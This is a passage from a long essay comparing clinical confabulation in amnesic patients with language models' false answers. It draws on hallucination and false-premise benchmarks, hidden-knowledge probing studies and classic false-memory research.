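Dalla Barba rejects the gap-filling hypothesis altogether. In *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, he and Valentina La Corte point out that a patient who confabulated to cover lapses should do so wherever memory fails. Yet confabulators do not invent answers in every area where their memory is faulty. Dalla Barba and La Corte write that confabulators also do not invent answers when asked what they did on a particular day in March 1985 or who led Mexico in 1975, questions to which healthy people normally reply that they do not know. The two therefore call the gap-filling account "disconfirmed".

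The results from Nahum and colleagues support this argument. They used Dalla Barba's questionnaire, which includes questions of this kind, and confabulated answers to those questions were so rare that the team did not analyse them separately.

Some confabulators, however, do answer questions that nearly everyone else would decline. C, the patient with Korsakoff's syndrome, had a raised score on the "don't know" questions about personal events. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, by Michael Kopelman, reports a similar pattern in an earlier patient, AB. C said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the previous year, and that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur. The job answer may have filled a gap, but C did not invent it, because he had been an aircraft technician 30 years earlier.

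Dalla Barba's conclusion and that of the 2012 study, whose senior author was Schnider, conflict less than they seem to. Dalla Barba denies that a wish to cover gaps explains confabulation in general, and the evidence supports him, because many confabulators leave obvious gaps unfilled. Schnider and his co-authors claim only that such a wish explains some momentary confabulations. That narrower claim is better described as "unproven" than as "disconfirmed".

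Neither kind of question covers patients who have an earlier answer to defend, a situation in which gap-filling seems most likely. Bortolotti describes Henry, a man with frontal damage who said correctly that he had four children but claimed to have been married for four months, when he had been married for 30 years. When someone asked how he could have four children after four months of marriage, he said that they were adopted. His mistake about the marriage might be an old memory out of place, but he seems to have made up the adoption to remove the contradiction. The examiners who asked about Princess Lolita did not confront patients with contradictions in this way, so their results provide little evidence about how patients respond in that situation.

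### Habits and memories out of place

Most confabulations contain less invention than the gap-filling hypothesis suggests. According to Dalla Barba and La Corte, they consist largely of habits, repeated events and well-learned information that a patient mistakes for a specific event. A patient who has been in hospital for weeks may say that yesterday he went to work and had dinner at home as usual. In a study they cite, bizarre or implausible stories made up less than 5 per cent of all confabulations.

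When a doctor asked a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome how her illness began, she described a sore throat so bad that she could not go to school, and said that her mother had called the doctor. The story would sound plausible to someone who did not know her age or diagnosis. C's stories similarly drew on the distant past. He spoke of a Christmas visit to his parents with his girlfriend, and of his recent wedding in Lancaster. Both events were real but had happened many years earlier, and he and his wife had long since separated.

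An experiment by Serra and colleagues gives this account some support. They showed patients some items once and others four times, then tested which ones the patients took to be unique. Confabulators treated the repeated items as if they had seen them once, but amnesic patients who did not confabulate did not make this mistake. Someone with this difficulty could mistake a dinner he has often eaten for the one he ate last night.

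Habits do not explain every case. A patient called MG, waiting for a brain scan, told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital to accompany a friend. He said the neurologist admitting the friend had noticed that MG also had neurological problems and had sent him for a scan. The radiologist suspected nothing, but the friend did not exist, and there is no evidence that MG had ever made such a visit. Dalla Barba and La Corte suggest that when no habit fits, the hippocampus, a temporal lobe structure essential for memory, may supply the best explanation of the patient's present situation. This is similar to Pick's automatic gap-filling, although they reject the motive older authors attached to it.

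The fake questions also have a weakness, because a habit can supply an answer to "What did you do yesterday?" but hardly to "Where is Bleumont?" The low scores therefore show that patients do not fill every kind of gap, but they are weaker evidence about gaps in a patient's own life, where confabulation is most common. The question about March 1985 is a better test of those gaps, and most patients pass it.

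### Invented terms as a test for language models

The equivalent test for a language model uses names that are not in its training data. *HalluLens* (2025) describes one version, in which a program creates names for animals, plants and medicines and checks them against a reference source. A typical request is "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Since the animal does not exist, the researchers count any information about it as a hallucination.

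*PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) is a much larger collection, with more than 60,000 invented terms and names. A program makes each term by replacing half the words in a real one, sometimes with new words assembled from fragments. For example, "nuclear chemistry" becomes "entermolecule chemistry", which uses parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule". For events and works, the program attaches a common pattern such as "Battle for" to a specific item such as "Wagner". It then discards anything that already appears in a corpus of more than 2.3 trillion tokens. Two fluent English speakers rated the results about as plausible as rare real terms and names.

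Jung and Gonen tested six open-weight models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters each, on the full set. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each reply was an abstention, and all other replies counted as hallucinations. On a sample of 120 replies, Gemini agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

The six models differed widely in how often they answered. Google's Gemma 3-12B answered 73.3 per cent of the questions and Mistral AI's Mistral 7B answered 33.9 per cent, while Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B answered only 9.1 and 7.3 per cent. Jung and Gonen also tested other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, on parts of the collection. They report that larger models, reasoning models and models specialised for medicine or law often abstained less than small general ones.

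The error rate also depended on the wording of the question. The six models were wrong 16.2 per cent of the time when Jung and Gonen asked whether a term existed, and 33.4 per cent of the time when they asked what it meant. A model can therefore correctly deny that a term exists and still define it for a user who assumes that it does.

Some of these errors are more reasonable than the score suggests. The invented medical term "levamisole dermatitis", for example, combines the name of a real drug with the word for skin inflammation. A model that explains it as a skin reaction to the drug has interpreted it sensibly, but its reply still counts as a hallucination. A patient who guesses that a water-cove is a small inlet would also lose a point.

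A low rate of made-up answers can also make a model look better than it is. Jung and Gonen found that models that often abstained on invented terms also tended to abstain relatively often on real ones. A program that answered "I don't know" to everything would get a perfect score on invented terms, even though it would be useless.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), an audit of a language model that runs on users' own devices, tested the model on 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about a property of something that does not exist. The model abstained on 30.9 per cent of them and confidently made up answers to the other 69.1 per cent. It refused only 0.7 per cent of 150 questions that did have answers. A comparable Gemma model made up answers to about 26 per cent of the false-premise questions, and a Llama model to 13 per cent, so small size does not explain the result.

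### When the question supplies the falsehood

Many questions without a true answer are about real things but contain a false assumption. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) tested models that were current at the start of 2026 on 350 such questions about quantum computing. One question contains the assumption that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring large numbers, solves every problem in a famously hard class called NP-complete. A correct reply has to reject that assumption.

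Even strong models were less reliable at correcting a mistaken question than at answering a sound one. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected 65.7 per cent of the mistaken questions, GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 61.1 per cent, and their scores were 14 to 17 points higher on ordinary open-ended questions about the same field. A wrong answer about Shor's algorithm does not show that a model would invent a princess who never existed, because the model may just have the facts about the algorithm wrong.

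*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) gives clearer evidence that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. It tested models with questions about false claims, worded at five levels according to how strongly they presupposed that the claim was true. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, was right 78.8 per cent of the time at the lowest level and 29.6 per cent at the highest, with its reasoning set to medium. With reasoning off, its accuracy fell from 72.7 to 15.5 per cent. The accuracy of Qwen 3 32B, also with reasoning on, fell from 78.9 to 52.9 per cent. A model's weights are the same for every wording, so missing knowledge alone cannot explain drops of this size.

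Ordinary users ask questions with false premises without meaning to trick anyone. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, where about a quarter of the questions rest on a false premise. The small open models it tested answered 500 false-premise questions as fluently as 500 sound ones. Asking a model directly whether the premise was sound did little to distinguish the two groups. Qwen2.5-7B gave the sound questions an average soundness score of 0.93 and the false-premise questions 0.84.

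*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) separates two situations that the term "gap-filling" conflates. When a problem lacks information needed for the answer, models tend to notice. When the user fills that gap with a falsehood that nothing supports, models tend to build on it. The paper compared unsupported premises that were equally coherent and found that models adopted only the ones they could use to reach an answer.

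### Patients and models side by side

The patients' percentages below are average scores divided by 15, the number of fake questions. The last column gives the nearest available figure for real questions that the person or model could not answer. A dash means the study did not report one.

| Who or what was tested | Fake or false-premise questions answered as if sound | Real questions with unknown answers |
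|---|---|---|
| 12 healthy people (Schnider and colleagues) | 5% | – |
| 10 amnesic patients who did not act on confabulations (Schnider and colleagues) | 7% | – |
| 5 amnesic patients who did (Schnider and colleagues) | 21% | – |
| 25 amnesic patients (Nahum and colleagues) | 4% | Confabulated answers "extremely rare" |
| Six small open models, asked whether a term exists (Jung and Gonen) | 16.2% | Rare real terms also prone to invention |
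| The same six models, asked what a term means (Jung and Gonen) | 33.4% | Rare real terms also prone to invention |
| On-device model (*Confidently Wrong, Silently So*) | 69.1% | Refused 0.7% of answerable questions |
| Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro (*Quantum-Audit*) | 34–39% not answered correctly | 19–25% of open-ended questions not answered correctly |

Most amnesic patients declined to answer nearly all the questions about things that do not exist, while some language models answered most of the ones they were given. Beren compares a chatbot to an amnesic patient who invents a story instead of admitting ignorance. That description fits some chatbots better than most of these patients.

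The percentages do not support a finer ranking. Schnider and colleagues could compare their patients with healthy people of similar age and education, who also occasionally answered a fake question. Language models have no such baseline, so researchers can only compare them with one another or check how often they refuse sound questions.

The instructions also differed. "What is a water-cove?" implies that water-coves exist, so the closest match in Jung and Gonen's results is the 33.4 per cent rate for questions about meaning. But the patients answered an examiner in person, and half of their questions were about real things, many of them easy. An unfamiliar name may stand out among familiar ones, but a model that receives an invented term on its own doesn't have that contrast.

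Post-training also complicates the comparison between people and models. Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 3-12B both produce text one token at a time, yet Gemma made up answers ten times as often. Much of that difference probably comes from how developers trained each model to answer or decline, so a high rate applies to a particular version of a model, and a later version could behave quite differently. A patient's score reflects both an injury and a lifetime of learning when to say "I don't know".

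Šardi and Repovš (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Paradigm for Eliciting Confabulation in Humans and LLMs*, propose to reduce these differences by giving people and language models parallel tasks. The prompts would be ambiguous or misleading, so that answering correctly requires checking an initial answer. Šardi and Repovš expect models to confabulate more as the prompts become vaguer, but they have not yet reported results. Such a test would have to rely mainly on general knowledge, because a model has no personal past to ask about, but patients confabulate least about general knowledge.

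## Whether the word implies a broken memory

Another complaint about "confabulation" does not depend on whether anyone fills gaps. Patients who confabulate usually have brain damage and a poor memory, so someone who says that a chatbot confabulates may seem to credit it with a memory that has gone wrong. The argument has four steps:

1. Confabulation is false memory that results from damage.
2. To say that a language model confabulates is therefore to imply that it has a memory which normally works and has now failed.
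3. A language model has no such memory.
4. The word therefore misleads people about language models.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater, the philosophers who call ChatGPT's output bullshit, rely mostly on the second step. They think the word "confabulation" suggests that something exceptional happens only when the output is false, when the program fills a gap in its memory. In fact, the program predicts the next token in the same way whether the sentence turns out true or false. They also object that the word implies the program is generally trying to pass on accurate information, because they think its answers track the truth only indirectly and incidentally.

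Pantsar and Fabry use the word in its narrow sense, as a fault of memory, and adopt a definition by the philosopher Sarah Robins. On her definition, a person confabulates when they seem to remember an event that has no relation to anything in their past, or resembles something in it only by coincidence. A chatbot has not lived through anything it could later seem to remember, so Pantsar and Fabry conclude that it cannot confabulate in this sense, even metaphorically.

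That argument comes from Pantsar and Fabry's 2024 preprint, which discussed three popular metaphors. The abstract of the version they later published in the journal Synthese names only two, hallucinating and bullshitting. The change may just reflect which words people use most, and it is not evidence that they have given up the argument.

### Damage without confabulation, and confabulation without damage

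Defining confabulation as the product of a broken memory fits Korsakoff's patients, but it fails as a general definition. Psychiatric Times reports that healthy people have produced provoked confabulations in experiments, and that many researchers, including Kopelman, regard these as a normal way of coping with a weak memory.

Healthy people confabulate much less readily than some patients. In a study by Nathaniel-James and Frith, 12 people with schizophrenia and 12 people without it listened to six stories and then retold them. All the patients added something that was not in the stories, but only one of the others did. The number of additions was associated with difficulty in suppressing inappropriate responses, which is not a fault in storing memories.

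Many amnesic patients never confabulate, and the severity of a patient's amnesia does not predict how much they confabulate. People with Korsakoff's syndrome usually stop confabulating in the chronic stage of the illness, though their memory stays poor, so a damaged memory is not enough to produce confabulation. Researchers have also described confabulation in people with no memory deficit.

In 1996, Schnider and colleagues gave amnesic patients recognition tests using meaningless designs, invented words and drawings of familiar things. Patients who acted on their confabulations did about as well on all three tests as the other amnesic patients. The number of false words a patient added when recalling a word list was not significantly correlated with any of the three scores. But the correlations were between 0.22 and 0.31, and a study of 16 people could easily miss a real link of that size.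 The results rule out a close link between confabulation and failure to store new information, but a modest link remains possible.

Single cases are harder to explain away. The 62-year-old woman whose small stroke left her storage normal was asked whether she recognised one of her examiners, and she named him correctly. She then said that they had done physiotherapy together that morning and worked at the computer, where he had shown her a camel made of dots. She had had physiotherapy, but not with him. She had regular computer training, but never with him and not that morning. The camel came from a test she had taken two weeks earlier. Nearly every element of the story was a real memory, but she had combined them wrongly. Schnider and colleagues conclude that patients like her "need not have a 'gap in memory'".

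This woman did have brain damage, as did the other patients who acted on their confabulations. The first step is therefore partly right. Clinical confabulation usually follows an injury, but the injury doesn't have to destroy the memories.

### Harnad and the impostor

In August 2025, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad published a conversation with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Skywritings' *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025). He argued there that "confabulation" describes some errors of language models much better than "hallucination", and that this has "nothing to do with the memory errors" that neurologists study. He pointed instead to Capgras syndrome, in which a person insists that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and to Cotard syndrome, in which people may insist that they are dead.

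Harnad's examples count against the claim that confabulation is always false memory. A man with Capgras syndrome may remember his wife perfectly well but mistakenly believe that the woman in front of him is an impostor. Doctors still describe his story about her as a confabulation.

The examples give much less reason to think that language models resemble such patients. The explanation of the likeness in the published conversation comes from Claude, not Harnad. It says that the patient has a strange feeling that a familiar face is unfamiliar and makes up a story to account for it, much as a language model generates a coherent falsehood. Harnad replied that patients feel something and Claude does not. He compared the patients with healthy people facing a contradiction, such as a smoker who knows the medical evidence and invents far-fetched excuses. If people make up these stories because a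 contradiction is uncomfortable, a program without feelings has no such reason to make one up.

Another of Harnad's examples also fits awkwardly with his main claim. He says that Clive Wearing, a musician with profound amnesia, confabulates to cover the absence of memories. This differs from having false memories, but it is still a problem of memory, and his explanation relies on the gap-filling hypothesis, which the evidence from other patients does little to support. Harnad adds that nobody knows the mechanism behind such cases, so the likeness remains a suggestion.

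### Whether the damage has to come along with the word

Even if every human confabulation did come from damage, the second step would not follow. The theory of metaphor that Pantsar and Fabry use allows the mapping between two domains to be quite loose, so some parts of the source may have no counterpart in the target. A man who says he is a little rusty means that he is out of practice, and the iron has no counterpart in him. In the same way, a writer could apply "confabulation" to language models because the false answers are plausible and nobody intends to deceive, without implying a brain injury.

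Readers may still assume that the model is damaged, especially if they know the word from hospitals. This mistake could have practical consequences. A doctor treating confabulation hopes to restore the memory or judgement the patient had before the illness. A developer usually has no earlier, working version of the model to restore, because the model never gave reliable answers to the questions it gets wrong.

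Hicks, Humphries and Slater object for a different reason, which is that a program draws tokens in the same way for a true sentence and a false one. That is true, but if Kopelman is right, much the same holds for human memory, since the process that usually produces true recollections sometimes produces false ones. Psychologists call the false ones confabulations without supposing that a special process made them. The shared process therefore makes the word wrong for language models only if it also makes it wrong for healthy people.

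### What a language model has in place of a personal past

A language model has no episodic memory of a life, so Pantsar and Fabry are right about the narrow sense they discuss, but their definition is stricter than clinical usage. The patient C described his wedding of many years before as a recent event. Because he was remembering something real, his story would not count as a confabulation by Robins's definition, and nor would those of many patients who mistake old habits for yesterday's events. Clinicians also do not confine the word to a patient's personal past. C's doctors recorded his claim that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur.

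The comparison has some basis in semantic memory. A person may know that Paris is the capital of France without remembering when or where she learned it. Similarly, a language model can produce "Paris", but its weights ordinarily contain no usable record of which web page or book the answer came from.

The weights also contain no list of facts that engineers could look up, as in a database. The same weights help predict many different passages, so a fact exists in the network only as a tendency to give the right word a high probability. Researchers have tried to read facts from the internal numbers, but Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) point out in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that it is still an open question how reliably those methods show that a model holds a particular fact.

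Networks trained this way learn rare facts poorly, because learning one reduces the total penalty very little. Suppose a network gives the correct next token a probability of 0.01, for a penalty of 4.6, and learning the fact would raise the probability to 0.5 and cut the penalty to 0.69. The penalty would fall by 3.9 each time the fact appears. If the fact appears 10,000 times in the training text, the total reduction is about 39,000, and the optimisation procedure gets 10,000 chances to adjust the weights towards it. If the fact appears once, the reduction is only 3.9, and adjustments for other passages can easily outweigh the one made for it.

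Word order also affects what a network learns. A sentence that begins with the band Oasis and ends with the club where it first played, the Boardwalk, trains the network to predict the club from the band, but much less to predict the band from the club. Because of this effect, which researchers call the reversal curse, a model may correctly state where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

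### Facts that a model holds but does not state

A wrong answer about the Boardwalk could mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned it but could not produce it for this question. Calderon and colleagues compare the first case to empty shelves and the second to lost keys. They built a test to tell the two apart, ran it on 13 models using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, and graded more than four million answers.

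To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia text, typically about 100 words, stopping before the answer first appeared. This text closely resembled what the model would have processed in training. The model had to either continue the text or answer a question placed at the end of it. The researchers counted the fact as encoded if the model was right in more than half of its gradable attempts on either task.

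The test for knowing a fact was harder. The model had to answer all four of a set of ordinary questions correctly without the surrounding text, two in the original direction and two reversed. The team ran these questions with and without "thinking", the intermediate reasoning a model generates before its answer.

By these measures, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but models of this class could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without thinking. With thinking, models recalled 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. The gap between well-known and obscure facts was a few percentage points for encoding, but often more than 25 points for recall.

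The scoring rule probably exaggerates this contrast. Suppose a model had a 90 per cent chance of passing any encoding or knowledge question, independently of its other results. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99 per cent of facts, but all four knowledge questions for only 66 per cent. About a third of the facts would be classed as encoded but not known, even though the model was equally good at both kinds of question. If the chance fell to 80 per cent for obscure facts, encoding would drop by three points and knowledge by 25, which is close to the pattern in the results. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the true effect must be smaller, but some of the reported gap may come from the rule.

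The reversed questions provide clearer evidence. Models answered them less accurately than direct questions, but did equally well in both directions when choosing from a list of possible answers. If the reversed fact were missing, a list of answers should not remove the disadvantage. However, the figure of 95 to 98 per cent is specific to Wikipedia, which most developers use in training, and a model is unlikely to have stored the same share of facts from obscure sources such as parish newsletters.

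In *Inside-Out* (2025), Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for unstated facts inside the network. They gave three small open models from Meta, Mistral AI and Google about 1,700 questions on facts such as a person's spouse or a book's author. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from each model and added the correct one if it was missing. They then measured how well different methods ranked the answers.

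Their measure of knowledge takes every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer and counts how often the correct one gets the higher score:

K = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher / all pairs

Three of the methods used only the model's output probabilities. The fourth was a probe, a simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues trained to predict from the network's internal numbers whether an answer was correct. They tested it on questions it had not been trained on. They said the model had hidden knowledge if the probe ranked answers better than all three of the other methods.

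One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The results below are for Google's Gemma 2 9B, with two correct and four incorrect answers to rank. Matching each correct answer with each incorrect one gives eight pairs.

| Method of scoring the answers | Highest-scoring answer | Pairs in the right order |
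|---|---|---|
| Probability of generating the answer | BMW | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | BMW | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | BMW Group and Volvo Buses, tied | 5 of 8 |
| Probe of the internal numbers | Volvo Buses | 8 of 8 |

The model would have answered "BMW" about three times out of four. But the network also contained information favouring the right answer, Volvo, which became apparent when someone presented that answer to it.

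Across all questions, the probe scored on average 40 per cent higher than the best output-based method, though the gap was 57 per cent for Gemma and only 14 per cent for Llama. In 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Excluding questions where the model gave the correct answer in another wording lowers the share to 7.2 per cent.

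Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe with the model's own most likely answers as the correct examples, so the most obvious shortcut for it to learn was to score answers by how likely they were rather than whether they were correct. That shortcut would have worked against the result, because the probe would have given low scores to the answers that the model never produced.

The probe shows something closer to recognition than to recall, because it scores an answer after someone has supplied it. A person may likewise recognise a name that they could not bring to mind, and both research groups mention the tip-of-the-tongue state for this reason. Calderon and colleagues borrow the terms "encoding" and "recall" from the study of human memory, so their use of these words is not independent evidence that a model has a memory like ours. The measurements do show that a model sometimes gives a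 false answer even though its network contains information that favours the true one.

These results also count against a claim by Hicks and his co-authors in the Scientific American essay *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. They see little reason to believe that a chatbot's answers reflect anything represented inside it. In the models that Gekhman and colleagues tested, internal numbers carried information about which answers were correct. The models' output often reflected that information poorly, but this is different from not reflecting it at all. The evidence from inside the network covers only models with seven to nine billion parameters, and larger ones may differ.

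### Never stored, not retrieved or stored wrongly

An error about a fact can therefore arise in at least three ways, and the memory metaphor fits them unequally well.

A model may never have learned the fact it is asked for. If a village elects a mayor after the developers collect the training text, the model has no stored answer, and any name it produces is invented or guessed. "Broken memory" is a poor description of this case because the model, like a person who was never told the result, has not forgotten it.

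A model may have a fact in its weights but fail to produce it. The Volvo bus is an example, as is the Boardwalk club if the model can state the fact in the other direction. Of the three cases, this one most resembles a failure of memory in a person, especially a failure of retrieval, which most theories of confabulation include in some form as a cause. But the woman who talked about the camel had once been able to put her memories in order, whereas the model may never have been able to answer the reversed question.

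The weights may also favour a falsehood because the training text repeated it. Many books and websites claim, for example, that people use only a tenth of their brains. A model that learned this claim from them and reproduces it has retrieved what it stored, so neither a gap in memory nor a failure of retrieval explains its answer. De Boer and colleagues would call the model misinformed.

A language model can also lose something it once had. Gekhman and colleagues cite research from 2024 which found that further training on new facts can make a model answer falsely about facts it used to get right. Other studies they mention suggest that information about these facts may remain in the network after the model stops producing it. This is the nearest parallel to an injured memory, because the model was once in a better state and its developers can identify what changed. But this loss affects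 particular facts in particular models, and most invented answers can be explained without it.

### Supplying the missing fact

If a missing fact causes an error, supplying the fact should correct it. For example, a model that dates Bonhoeffer's distinction to 1904 should give 1901 once a search has found the right passage.

If the model gets the date right after being given a passage that contains it, that doesn't show whether the model had never stored the date or had stored it and failed to retrieve it. To tell the two apart, researchers have to supply only part of the fact and see how much is enough to produce the right answer.

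The Wikipedia test by Calderon and colleagues gives the model the context around a fact but leaves out the answer. If the error disappears, the answer probably came from the weights, though the model could also have guessed it from the context. The team tried to prevent this by choosing hard-to-guess answers and switching off the model's reasoning.

The three models were right 21.2 per cent of the time on average when they gave their single most likely answer. Accuracy rose to 23.7 per cent when the probe chose the best of 1,000 generated answers, and to 32 per cent when Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list. Even then, the probe chose wrongly for about two-thirds of the questions. Many of those facts were probably never stored, or were stored too weakly for the probe to find, which is plausible for small models and obscure questions.

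A search tool can give a model a document that states the answer, which neither experiment does. If the model still gets the answer wrong with such a document, the error needs some explanation other than a missing fact. Sometimes, though, the search itself fails. GPT-4's results improved when Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson connected it to the mathematical program Wolfram Alpha in 2023, but it often failed to put a problem into a form that the program could use. Current models are far better at using tools, but a search can still return the wrong page and leave the model without the fact it needs.

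In other cases a language model has the right information in its context, but a stronger pattern in its weights overrides it. People with Alzheimer's disease can make a similar error. When an examiner tells them an altered fairy tale, "Goldilocks and the Four Bears", and asks them to remember it, they often retell it with three bears, according to Psychiatric Times. They have just heard that there are four, but the familiar story is so well learned that it displaces the new one. Trick questions such as the one about Moses and the Ark can produce the same kind of error in a language model, even though it has the information it needs to answer correctly.

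The table sets out what each cause predicts. The entries follow from the definitions and are not measured rates.

| Cause of the false answer | Example | If the context supplies the surroundings but not the answer | If the context supplies a correct document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact never stored | An election held after training | Error remains, apart from lucky guesses | Error should disappear |
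| Fact stored but not retrieved | The band that first played at the Boardwalk | Error often disappears | Error should disappear |
| Falsehood stored | People use a tenth of their brains | Error probably remains | Depends on whether the document outweighs the learned claim |
| Nothing missing, but a familiar pattern takes over | Moses and the Ark | Error may remain | Error may remain |

A document can also introduce an error, because models are sensitive to context and can build on a false passage as well as a correct one, as they do when a user's question contains a false assumption. A high error rate with search switched on is therefore not, by itself, evidence of poor parametric knowledge. Researchers would first have to check whether the search found the right passage and whether that passage was true.

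### Which version of the argument survives

The four-step argument fails in its general form. People can confabulate without having lost the relevant memories, and a metaphor does not have to match its source in every respect. Language models also have something that works like a memory for general facts, and it sometimes fails in ways researchers can measure.

Pantsar and Fabry's version holds for a limited claim. No language model confabulates about its own past as C did about his wedding, and using the word for them in that sense is a mistake. This excludes a great deal, since patients confabulate mostly about their own lives. The argument does not rule out the broader sense of a false or ill-grounded account given without intent to deceive.

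Hicks, Humphries and Slater are right that "confabulation" should not suggest a special mechanism that operates only when a model is about to be wrong. The hidden-knowledge results are consistent with this, because the model generates "BMW" and "Volvo" by the same procedure. But that procedure can work on very different information. For one question the weights strongly favour the correct answer, for another they contain it but the model doesn't produce it, and for a third they contain nothing useful. Describing only the shared procedure leaves out this difference, which developers need to know when deciding whether to add training data, improve recall or give the model a document to consult.

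## How a plausible false answer is put together

A language model whose weights contain nothing useful about a question may still answer with a specific name and year. The woman who talked about the camel was just as specific about her physiotherapy and her computer session, and her details came almost entirely from real memories. If false answers are generally made of the same material as true ones, assembled in the same way, that would explain why they sound alike.

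### Remembering as reconstruction

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the classic evidence for this idea in his book *Remembering* (1932). He asked English readers to study a Native American folk tale, "The War of the Ghosts", and to retell it after various delays. Their versions were shorter and more conventional than the original. They left out supernatural events that made little sense to them and replaced unfamiliar things with familiar ones, so that canoes became boats. Bartlett concluded that people rebuild a story instead of replaying a stored copy. They use a few details they remember and a schema, his word for organised knowledge of how such things usually go.

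Schemas supply correct details too. A man who vaguely remembers a restaurant meal may say that a waiter brought the bill. He is inferring this, and he will nearly always be right. The inference produces a false memory only if that meal was unusual.

A question asked after an event can also contribute to a false answer. In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed 150 students a film of a car accident. They asked some students how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and others how fast when they "smashed" into each other. A week later, 32 per cent of the "smashed" group said they had seen broken glass, compared with 14 per cent of the "hit" group, although there was none in the film.

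The psychologist Daniel Schacter regards such errors as by-products of an adaptive memory system. *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) summarises the seven "sins" of memory that he explains this way, which include misattribution and suggestibility. Schacter and Donna Rose Addis later proposed that people imagine future events by recombining fragments of past ones. Someone rehearsing a difficult conversation, for example, has to separate old memories into parts and recombine them, and a system that can do this can also recombine them wrongly.

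People fill gaps in memory by reconstruction all the time, even when they are healthy and the memory is accurate. They do this without needing any wish to hide the gaps, so reconstruction is no reason to return to the claim that patients invent answers out of embarrassment.

### The word that was not on the list

James Deese devised the best-known laboratory test of false memory in 1959, and Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived it in 1995. Psychologists now call it the Deese–Roediger–McDermott, or DRM, procedure. An experimenter reads out a list such as this one:

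*bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn, drowsy*

Participants then write down all the words they can remember and are told not to guess. Every word on the list is associated with "sleep", but "sleep" itself, called the critical lure, is not on the list.

In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, which used 12-word lists, students wrote down the lure, a word that was not on the list, 40 per cent of the time. In their second, with 15-word lists, the figure was 55 per cent. In the recognition test that followed, students said they had heard the lure in 81 per cent of cases if they had already tried to recall the list, and in 72 per cent if they had done arithmetic instead. For words that had been on the lists, the figures were slightly lower, at 79 and 65 per cent.

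The rates depend heavily on the list. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists and found large differences, with some misleading 60 per cent of people or more. A figure such as 55 per cent therefore reflects the particular lists used as much as human memory.

*False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* (El Haj, Colombel and colleagues, 2020) describes two explanations. According to activation-monitoring theory, each word on the list activates its associates in memory, so "sleep" is activated repeatedly, and the person fails to notice where the activation came from. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store both exact details and the gist of what they heard, and "sleep" fits the gist. In both theories, the true words and the false one come from the same knowledge of how words are related, but the theories differ on why people do not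 reject the false one.

If confabulation were just more of this, patients with poor memories should produce more lures than healthy people. El Haj and colleagues report findings in both directions for people with Alzheimer's disease. In one experiment, patients produced more lures than healthy older adults when the strongest associates came at the end of the list, but not when they came at the start. In another study, patients produced fewer lures than healthy people. This makes sense because this kind of false memory requires some true memory, and a patient who has lost the gist of a list has nothing from which to construct "sleep".

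### A name, a year and a journal

Suppose a user asks a chatbot without a search tool for an article on confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome. Because the network has processed many reference lists, it gives high probabilities to surnames that often occur near those words, such as Kopelman or Schnider. Once the program has drawn a surname, the network gives high probabilities to years in which such articles appeared, then to title words that suit the subject, then to a neurology journal. Each choice is likely given the ones before it, but nothing in the process checks the finished reference against a catalogue of real articles.

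If a reference were assembled at random from 20 plausible authors, 30 years and 10 journals, there would be 6,000 possible combinations. If those authors had published 300 articles on the subject, each with a different combination, only 5 per cent of the combinations would belong to a real article. A trained network does much better than chance because it has learned which authors publish where, and it may reproduce a famous reference whole. For an obscure article, however, the general pattern can outweigh the little the network learned about that article. It may then produce a reference with a real author, a real journal and a believable title for an article that does not exist.

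Cao and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was more likely to accept a false combination when its parts had appeared more often. They gave the model long lists that paired made-up objects with made-up locations, with each object and location appearing in between one and 20 pairs. They then asked about pairs from the list and new pairs that recombined the same objects and locations. The model recognised 97 to 99 per cent of the real pairs, both when their parts had each appeared once and when they had each appeared 20 times. It also accepted 16.9 per cent of the false pairs when their parts had each appeared once, and 52.5 per cent when they had each appeared 20 times. False acceptances also became more common as the test went on and the context grew longer.

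The pairs were in the model's context, so the experiment did not test knowledge stored in its weights. If the same effect occurs with that knowledge, models should attribute more invented references to prolific authors than to obscure ones, because prolific authors' names have appeared beside many different titles and journals.

The camel story is a human error of this type, with real parts and false connections. El Haj and colleagues attribute some false memories in Alzheimer's disease to problems with binding, the process that ties an event to its place, time and the people involved.

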